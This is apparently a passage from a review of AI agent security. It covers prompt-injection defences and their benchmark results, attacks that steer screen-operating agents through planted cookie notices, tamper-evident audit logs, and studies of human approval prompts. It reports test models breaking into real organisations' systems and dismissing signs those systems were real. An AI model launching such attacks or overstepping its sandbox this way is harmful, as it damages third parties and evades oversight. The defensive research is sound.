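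*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to the original form of least privilege. It leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls before they run. Its rules can restrict both the tool and the details of the call, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one named person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information. A hidden instruction could cause the model to loosen the rules, so Progent compares the old and new rules using a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions need approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of revisions added permissions.

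With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without a notable loss of completed tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and the additions, no attack succeeded. The initial rules, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, alone reduced the share to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

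The newest comparison is less favourable to both systems. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested them on 15 downloadable models, 13 of them small. Each defence had to use the same model for all its roles, so a small model usually wrote Progent's rules and CaMeL's programs. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with 13,935 attacks on each defence. Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are a rough measure of cost.

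| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 (16.7%) | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 (4.9%) | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 (0.1%) | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent prevented about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with the 97% reported in its own paper. The most likely reason for the gap is the quality of the rules, which were written by small models in this test and by GPT-4o in the paper. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and 17 of its 20 failures occurred on a single model. But it completed only 42% as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of its runs ended without a working program, and on one model 68% did.

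Xu and colleagues conclude from these failures that a model's mistakes let attacks in when it writes the rules for what is permitted, but usually make the task fail when it writes the program that will run. Two other defences, IPIGuard and DRIFT, also depend on plans or constraints that the model writes, and they fell between Progent and CaMeL on both security and completed tasks. DRIFT had no successful attacks on four of the models, but it completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks on each of them, so this result is weak evidence that it can protect a useful agent.

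In CapLite, the system that Xu and colleagues built, the model does not decide permissions. The planner finalizes a list of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Fixed code then checks that each recipient, amount or account number appears in the user's own request. An employee who asked the invoice agent to "pay the latest invoice from supplier 114" would have to confirm the amount, because it appears only in the email. The tests counted every such request for confirmation as a failed task, so they somewhat understate how useful CapLite would be with a person available. Most of its failures had other causes, often a plan that left out a necessary action.

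CapLite's result of zero calls for some caution because its designers ran the comparison. Most of the attacks used one standard wording, though they also tried two attacks aimed at CapLite's design. The stronger reason to believe the result is that fixed code makes the decision, so attackers can't sway it with cleverer wording. Defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious text have fared worse against determined attackers.

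It is unclear how much CaMeL would reduce an agent's usefulness with the best current models. These models write far better code than the small models in this comparison, and the 77% in *ConfGuard* suggests that a capable planner recovers much of the loss. Within one family of small models, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased. Across all 15 models, though, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general ability and these failures.

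### What an attacker can still do

Even a perfect boundary lets an attacker cause harm through the actions it allows. The split invoice agent will pay a registered supplier who bills for goods that never arrived, because the payment breaks no rule. CapLite does not restrict the wording of a message body, so an attacker may be able to put false statements in an email to the right person. Progent checks only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, so it does not stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer.

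The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A call to an email tool sends an email, but a click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on where it lands. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

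Foerster and colleagues then showed that an attacker could choose which branch of its plan an agent followed. A sensible plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the team placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. The team had left out CaMeL's policies because a rule about clicks can't distinguish harmful clicks from harmless ones. They tested two cross-checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify the screenshot, and designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in each.

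Several permitted flows of information can also combine into a forbidden one. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses, along with side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the time a step takes.

Labels can get lost when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a value from an untrusted source can end up in the written instructions for a second agent. That agent's planner treats its instructions as trusted, so an attacker's text can reach the planner, which CaMeL was built to protect. The proposed fix is to send such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached. One company can do this for its own agents, but two companies would have to use compatible labels and trust each other to apply them honestly.

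Existing tests also miss slow attacks. An attacker might plant text in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect weeks later in a different task. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark that covers attacks lasting beyond a single session. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of security for an agent that remembers its past work, particularly if it trusts its own notes. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the finding that no such benchmark exists does not depend on fine judgments about categories.

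### Why good policies are hard to write

The argument that CaMeL is secure depends on correct policies, and whoever writes them has to know every tool, every legitimate use of it and every source that deserves trust. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which compares defences on several benchmarks, left CaMeL out of one comparison because its policies were specific to the benchmark they were written for, and a generic substitute would have replaced the core of the defence. It left out another system because someone would have had to audit the sensitive settings in each of 349 test environments. Companies with many different tools face much the same work.

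CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, using what the interpreter knows at that moment, so some sensible rules don't fit. For example, a company might want every incident ticket an agent opens to be closed or passed to a specialist before the agent finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no natural way to express this rule, because an agent breaks it by failing to act, which leaves no tool call to check. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the planner's program into a simplified model and checks all its possible paths before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the problem and tries again. Because the model is simplified, CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

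Having a language model write the rules saves effort, but it brings back some of the unreliability that the rules were supposed to remove. Progent's solver can prove that a revision adds no permissions, but it can't determine whether the original rules were too permissive or whether an added permission is a good idea. If the user approves every addition without reading it, much of the security depends on the model again.

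Other tasks don't suit this kind of separation, however good the policies are. If a manager tells an agent to "do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email", the email has to determine the agent's actions. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of systems that separate planning from reading. For ordinary work on a computer screen, their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance that the best models had without it. A company could accept that loss for payments but not for research or drafting, where a mistake does less harm. It would then have to keep the less restricted agent out of the payment system.

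### The Anthropic incidents: a boundary that did not exist

Sandboxing is the bluntest form of access separation. It cuts the agent off from outside systems altogether, which leaves few policies to get wrong. But it works only if the boundary is built correctly, and in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it was not.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. All four occurred in tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions.

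Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the connection was open. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

The statement in the prompt that there was no internet access had no effect on the network. It may have made matters worse. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently around real systems if they had been told they were online. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

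Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is a judgment by the company responsible, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute, since a machine with no route to the internet cannot reach anyone else's systems, whatever the model running on it does. The incidents are better evidence of how isolation fails in practice, because two organisations with strong reasons to be careful believed for months that the environments were isolated but had not tested whether they were.

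Checking the configuration would not have prevented every incident of that summer. OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from Anthropic's own. A sandbox has to be hard to break out of as well as closed, and it offers no protection when the test requires an open connection. US agencies have since published voluntary advice on hardening sandboxes, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

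The fault in Anthropic's tests would have been easy to find. The company acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address, and the test can be set not to start if the address responds. Without such a check, Anthropic had to review the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The fourth incident was in a set of records that the review had left out and that Anthropic came across only in August.

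## What must an audit log record, and what does logging achieve?

An audit log is a record of an agent's actions and their context, kept so that someone else can later check what happened. Companies keep these logs to detect harm in time to limit it, to reconstruct it afterwards, and to deter people from causing it. Anthropic was able to reconstruct the 2026 break-ins from its records of test runs, but for about six months no one had used those records to discover the break-ins.

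A log helps detect problems only if a person or program reads it soon after each event. It helps reconstruct events only if it is complete, trustworthy and still available when someone needs it. It deters people only if they expect a check and fear the result. Researchers have shown that developers can build detailed, tamper-evident logs for agents with little loss of speed. There is also good evidence that checking records can reduce losses, but it comes from an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia.

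### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a log must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's behaviour. Such a verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what guarantees that the record is genuine. Each part depends on a different property of the log, so the log must meet five conditions.

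Action recoverability means the log includes the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately, because a log can list every action and still be useless. Suppose the invoice agent makes five tool calls, and an auditor needs six facts about each. A log with only the tool's name and the time covers 100% of the calls but holds 33% of the facts. The auditor could see that the agent edited a supplier's record but not which account number it entered.

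Lifecycle coverage means the log also records the stages around each action, such as refusals, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay €9,600, the payment tool rejects the payment because of the €5,000 limit, and the agent then makes two payments of €4,800. A log of successful calls would show only two ordinary payments. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of stages the log captures and the amount of activity in the missing ones, since a missing stage might contain one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that an auditor may be unable to tell a stage that never happened from one the log missed. Marking the start and end of every stage might solve this.

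Policy checkability means that someone can determine mechanically, from the log alone, whether the agent complied with a rule. The paper considers rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires a person's prior approval", but not rules that call for judgment, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through the tool and the agent to the person who started the task. The trail often breaks where one agent delegates to another, because the log may show that agent B called an outside service but not that agent A gave it the job. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents could create further agents to do parts of a task, and that nobody had a way to determine when this had happened.

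Evidence integrity means an auditor can trust the record. Nian and colleagues call it the foundation for the other four, because someone who can secretly edit a log can make it appear to satisfy them all. Their scale has four levels: no protection, storage that allows additions but no deletions, a chain of cryptographic hashes, and digital signatures. Only two of the earlier approaches they compared offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

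Companies still have to decide how good a log needs to be, because the paper sets no passing score for any of its measures. The paper also argues only informally that five conditions are enough, and the researchers accept that future agents may require more.

### A log of the €4,800 payment

Suppose the company in the invoice case has a rule that a person must approve any change to a supplier's bank details. The rule is only a written one, so the database will accept an unapproved change. A good log of the theft might look like this, with each entry also naming the agent, the credential it used and the employee who set up the task:

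| Entry | Time | Action | Details | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Read email | Invoice from supplier 114, full text stored | Not required |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Look up supplier | Supplier 114, account ending 3391 | Not required |
| 3 | 10:02:16 | Change bank details | Supplier 114, account ending 3391 replaced by account ending 7720 | None given |
| 4 | 10:02:17 | Check payment limit | €4,800 is below €5,000 | Not required |
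| 5 | 10:02:18 | Pay | €4,800 to account ending 7720 | Not required |

An investigator can see where the money went, when the account number changed, and that the change broke the rule. Without the approval column, the investigator could still see where the money went, when the account number changed, and that the payment was under the limit. But entry 3 would look the same whether or not a manager had phoned the supplier and approved the new account that morning. Nobody could tell from the log whether the agent had broken the rule, even with a thousand more entries that lacked approval information.

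Nian and colleagues prove the general point. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let R be the set of all fields the log contains about the steps relevant to that rule. By their definition, a check can return "complied" or "violated" only if F ⊆ R. If any needed field is missing from all of those records, the rule is undecidable. The approval could appear in its own entry instead of in entry 3, but it has to appear somewhere.

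The researchers admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition. In practice, it means that before a company designs the log, it has to choose the rules it will want to check, because later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace. The definition is slightly too strict. A rule that payments above €5,000 need approval involves two fields, the amount and the approval, but an investigator who sees an amount of €4,800 does not need to check the approval to know that the payment complied.

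Small choices about format affect what an investigator can conclude. Entry 3 reads "none given" because an empty box could also mean that the approval system had failed to report. Entry 1 has to preserve the email as the model received it, because a picture of what a clerk would see would not show the white text on the white background, which explains the theft.

Even the full log shows only that the agent read the email before it changed the account. Nian and colleagues note that typical traces record what each step did but not what it relied on. So the investigator has to infer the cause from the order of events and the wording of the email. This is easy here but would be much harder if the agent had read 300 documents first.

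### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Someone with access to the log might want to change it after the theft. An employee who should have been supervising the agent, for example, could replace "none given" in entry 3 with a manager's name. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share one. The chain calculates a fingerprint for each entry as follows:

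h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_{i-1} is the previous entry's fingerprint, and || means joining the two end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Changing entry 3 changes h_3, which changes h_4, which changes h_5. An auditor who wrote down h_5 on the evening of the payment can later recalculate the chain from the entries, find a different final value, and conclude that someone has altered the log.

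The chain alone does not protect against someone who controls all of it. That person can change entry 3, recalculate h_3, h_4 and h_5 in a fraction of a second, and overwrite the old values. The altered log is then internally consistent, and only a copy of the original h_5 stored elsewhere can expose the change.

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it, so an intruder without the key cannot sign a rewritten chain. A deployer that holds its own key, however, can rewrite its log and sign the new version. Signed records are the top level on the scale in *Auditable Agents*, but they offer little protection against such a deployer unless an outsider has kept an earlier signed value.

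*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for the case where its keeper is completely untrustworthy. The log keeper must sign and publish a commitment with each new event, a short value that fixes the entire log up to that point. The programs that submit events pass these commitments on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. An auditor can then demand proof that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. If the log keeper has signed two incompatible histories, it cannot supply that proof.

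The company in the invoice case could do something similar by sending the latest fingerprint to its accountants every evening. Each fingerprint would protect only the entries already in the log, and only from later changes. An employee who altered entry 3 in the afternoon, before that day's fingerprint was sent, would escape detection. Similarly, if a company signs its old logs after an incident, the signature can show that nothing has changed since the signing, but not that the log was accurate before.

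A simple chain is slow to check because the auditor needs every entry between the two points of interest. Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree instead. Each pair of entries has a joint fingerprint, each pair of pairs has another, and so on up to a single value at the top. To check one entry, an auditor needs only a few fingerprints from each level. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was present took 3 kilobytes of data, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day. These results show feasibility for ordinary system logs, but the method doesn't depend on what the entries describe, so it should work equally well for agents.

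### Who should write the log?

Hash chains and signatures cannot reveal an event that was never logged or correct an entry that was false when written. The log's accuracy therefore depends on the program that writes the entries.

The agent should not be the program that writes the log. An attacker who can plant an instruction to change a bank account can also plant one to record the change as approved or leave it out of the log. Agents can already alter files that affect their later behaviour. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, they found a skill (a set of instructions for a type of task) that told the agent to modify its long-term memory file. An agent's notes may help an investigator understand what it was trying to do, but they are weak evidence of what it did.

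It is more reliable to keep the log in the software that attaches the credential to each tool call. That software can record each request before passing it on, along with any refusal and the tool's reply. The agent then needs no permission to write to the log, which follows the principle of least privilege. This works only if the agent has no other route to the tool. If the agent can also pay through the bank's website in a browser, the payment may never appear in the log.

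The company can look for such gaps by comparing its log with someone else's record. If the bank lists 212 payments for the day and the log lists 211, one payment bypassed the log. The comparison covers only what the other party can see. As Chan and colleagues point out, a tool provider knows only about the requests that reach its own service. The bank can confirm that the company paid €4,800, but it has no record of the email that led to the payment.

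### How well have logging tools performed in tests?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that they developed themselves.

Researchers used a program called Agent Audit to search the code of six prominent open-source agent projects for security flaws. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce a trustworthy log. This is reasonable, but the search did not measure logging directly.

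The total of 617 may also overstate the number of real flaws. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of the dismissed findings reflected deliberate features of OpenClaw's design, so we can't assume the same error rate for the six projects.

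The results for Aegis are more useful because they are good evidence that a company can keep a detailed, tamper-evident log without noticeably slowing its agents. Aegis is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It inspects each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it keeps a signed, hash-chained record of each call and its outcome. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay unless a call had to wait for a person.

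Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results come from a narrow test and concern blocking rather than logging. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Independent tests may also find weaker results, as they did for the access-control system Progent. If errors are independent, a 1.2% false alarm rate means that about 21% of tasks with 20 harmless calls would trigger at least one false alarm.

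The third set of results is about identifying which agent wrote what when logs are missing. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In tests on groups of four to six agents that wrote a text together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the correct agent from the text alone.

In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, a measure of correct attribution to agents fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for rival methods. With so few agents, random guessing might do about as well as the higher figures if the measure were simply the share of correct guesses, but the rivals' very low scores suggest it is stricter. The method identifies who wrote a passage, but it can't show who made a payment or whether an agent broke a rule, so it would add little to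 the investigation of the invoice theft. It also works only if the developer builds it in beforehand.

None of the three studies tested a complete audit, in which someone uses a deployed agent's log to reach a verdict about a known violation. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant violations in an agent's work, give some investigators a full log and others a typical one, and compare how often each group identified what went wrong. Until then, the claim that better logs lead to better verdicts rests mainly on reasoning, although the example of the missing approval field makes that reasoning persuasive.

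### Does logging reduce harm?

In the insurers' data, the link between logging and fewer incidents may only reflect good management. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The sample covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

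Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* measured missing spending on village roads as the difference between what villages reported spending and what engineers independently estimated from the quantity and price of everything used. Raising the share of projects the government audited from the usual 4% or so to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. According to the working paper version, officials announced the higher chance of an audit, and the reduction more than justified the cost.

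The experiment is evidence that checking records improves outcomes, but it did not test whether keeping them does, because the villages it compared already had expenditure reports. The villages differed in how likely an auditor was to look. The reports alone would not have revealed the missing money, because the people who spent the money wrote them. Finding it required an outside measurement, just as finding a payment missing from an agent's log may require a bank statement.

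Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. Greater participation had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing spending on materials, perhaps because workers notice when they are underpaid but cannot easily tell how much gravel is in a road. Giving all of a company's staff access to an agent's log may likewise achieve little if nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility to check it.

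The effect on village officials probably depended on their fear of exposure, and an agent may have no equivalent fear. Olken's result therefore applies most directly to the people around the agent. A manager who expects an audit has a reason to phone the supplier before approving a new account number, and a deployer has a reason not to loosen the payment limit. An anonymous attacker abroad has much less to fear. To test whether a model behaves differently when its instructions mention an audit, researchers could run the same tasks with and without the warning.

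Hospital access logs depend on a similar fear. Doctors and nurses may need any patient's file in an emergency, so strict limits on access could delay treatment. A hospital can instead give staff broad access and record who opens each file. A nurse curious about a neighbour's illness then has to consider that someone may ask why they opened the file. This is a reason to log what the employees who supervise agents do, as well as what the agents do.

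A log that nobody reads doesn't help detect anything, and it deters people only while they believe someone is reading it. Its tamper protection also fails because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, tampering goes undiscovered if nobody examines the log. The log can still help reconstruct what happened once someone notices the harm in another way. In the invoice case, the real supplier might ask weeks later why it hasn't been paid. By then the log can show how the loss happened, but it probably can't help reverse it.

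Reading every log entry is rarely practical. If the company handles 500 invoices a day and each produces five entries, one person reading each entry for ten seconds would need almost seven hours. Checking a random 5% of invoices would take about 20 minutes, but it would catch a single theft only one time in 20. Random checks work better against repeated misconduct. If there were 50 thefts, the same 5% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one.

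Searching for rule violations is more effective than either. A program can list every change of bank details that has no recorded approval, and a person can review the list in a few minutes. The search depends on the same approval field that made the rule checkable. Whether such searches can run fast enough to stop a payment is a question about live monitoring.

### Privacy, volume and retention

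The details that help an investigator use a log would also be valuable to a thief. A full log of the invoice agent would contain every supplier's bank details and the complete text of its emails. Data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect. Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logs can conflict with this requirement, but do not resolve the conflict.

One compromise is to keep sensitive material out of the main log. The entry for an email could contain only a fingerprint of the text, while the text goes into a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. An investigator could check that an email from the store matches the fingerprint. Deleting the email later leaves the log intact, but the fingerprint alone can't show what the email contained, so nobody can prove that the hidden instruction was there if it is discovered only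 after the deletion.

Fingerprints protect long texts better than short ones. Someone who knows the format of a bank account number can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match, so the company would have to mix a secret value into the calculation. Nian and colleagues suggest fingerprints, redaction, encryption and selective recording as ways to address the privacy problem, but have not shown which would leave a log good enough for an audit.

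Keeping everything only briefly is not a good solution either, because some harm emerges slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job applicants. Bias in its decisions may become visible only when someone compares many hires over a long period. Attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory are also slow, and Chu warns that there may be nothing unusual to detect either when the text is planted or when it takes effect. If a company deletes its logs after 14 days, the record of how the text got in could be gone before anyone sees the harm.

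Retention periods can instead vary with the importance of the event. The company might keep changes to bank details for seven years and routine lookups for 90 days. If it deletes entries from a simple hash chain, an auditor can no longer recalculate the values that depended on them. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows agreed deletions. The program that submits an event can mark it as important, and the tree carries that mark up through every level. The log keeper can then delete unmarked entries and still prove that it has deleted no marked ones. But someone has to judge an event's importance when it is recorded, and a lookup that seemed routine may turn out to be the start of an attack.

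Storage is a smaller problem for the invoice agent than for an agent that takes thousands of steps or works from screenshots. For most companies, the time people spend reading logs and the damage if the logs leak are likely to be bigger problems than storage. Both are reasons to record in full the fields that known rules require, and to be more selective about everything else.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves out

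A single task often passes through software from several companies, each with its own log. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits, so a good logging standard within MCP could spread quickly.

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits the July 2026 revision of MCP with giving companies central control over which agents may use which systems. Duraphe mainly criticizes the protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. This criticism is largely right about logging but needs qualifying for tracing.

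A trace links records of the same task in different systems by sending a shared identifier with each request. Developers were already doing this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but, as a proposal from the project explains, two programs might break the link by giving the identifier different names. The protocol's July revision standardized the names. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a trace that starts in the user's application can now follow a tool call through the MCP server to any services the server contacts. The identifier shows which records belong together, but the standard does not specify what those records must contain.

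The same revision began to phase out MCP's logging feature. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) directs developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does, or to a program's ordinary error output. Auditors lose little, because the old feature let a tool send diagnostic messages to the agent's software only on request and with almost no rules about content. The messages also could not include personal identifying information, which an audit log sometimes needs.

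The Python development kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) traces every message through OpenTelemetry by default, which gives developers useful raw material for an audit log. The MCP specification recommends that an agent's software log its tool use for audit purposes, but it does not require this or define a format. A log could follow the recommendation and still omit approvals.

There is little sign that a format is coming soon. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project listed audit trails among the problems large companies were running into. It described this group of problems as the least defined of its four priorities, and the group had no working group yet. The project's August roadmap reports progress for large companies mainly on authorisation. Its new priorities include agent identity, which would help with attribution, but the roadmap does not mention audit trails.

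A company can define its own log format for the agents it runs, but holding other companies' agents to the same standard would take a shared list of required fields and some means of enforcing it. As a modest start, Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers would disclose which actions, stages, rules and responsible parties their logs cover, how they protect the logs, and what happens if logs go missing. Without such an agreement, even if a shared trace linked the company's record of the €4,800 payment to the bank's, both records could omit whether a person had approved the new account number.

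## Can human approval, stop controls and automatic monitors catch bad actions in time?

An audit log usually reveals a theft after the money has gone. Human approval, stop controls and automatic monitors can intervene before a harmful tool call runs or before the agent makes the next one. In the log of the €4,800 theft, the agent paid the attacker two seconds after it changed the account number, so a person could have prevented the payment only if the software had made the agent wait.

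In a large test with a coding agent, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, while an automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. People may do better when they have only a few important decisions to make, but the evidence for that is indirect. Stop controls can limit harm that builds up over minutes or hours if they stop everything the agent has started.

### Where developers place approval prompts

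An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. Some agents ask before almost every action, while others ask only at risky steps, or present a plan at the start and carry it out without asking again. In the 2025 survey by Staufer and colleagues, three command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

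A product can also require approval in one setting but not in another. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. An invoice agent that starts whenever an email arrives could therefore act without anyone's approval.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six features of their screens and menus that regulators could require:

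- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over its work
- a "watch mode", in which the agent continues on a sensitive site only under the user's direct supervision
- rules that users write themselves, for example about when the agent must ask
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still intact

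The study suggests that regulators start with the features companies have the least commercial reason to offer, such as displaying a sandbox's condition. It also warns that watch mode does not guarantee attention, because a user can face the screen while thinking about something else. The study shows that developers can build most of these features, but it did not measure whether any of them prevents harm.

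### How people respond to prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users could approve this many prompts even if they read each one, because most commands are harmless. If one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

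A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

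That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts would probably not be enough unless they were also easier to understand.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it replaced most prompts with an automatic monitor. Still, its data on real use suggest that many programmers find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

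Programmers describe their own behavior somewhat more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

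People did much better in an experiment with short sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond those goals. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

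This is over four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the tasks were very different. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had frequent reminders that something might be wrong, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a session. Yan's participants also read a description, in everyday language, of what each action would do. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

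Showing participants fewer prompts did not help them block more overreach in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless or necessary actions in advance, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. They spent more time on each prompt than the first group but blocked slightly less of the overreach (53.9%).

### Standing rules and automation bias

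A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. An "allow" or "never" rule can reduce approval fatigue because a person decides once, with time to think. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach that came up. Overall, the group blocked only 39.6% of overreach.

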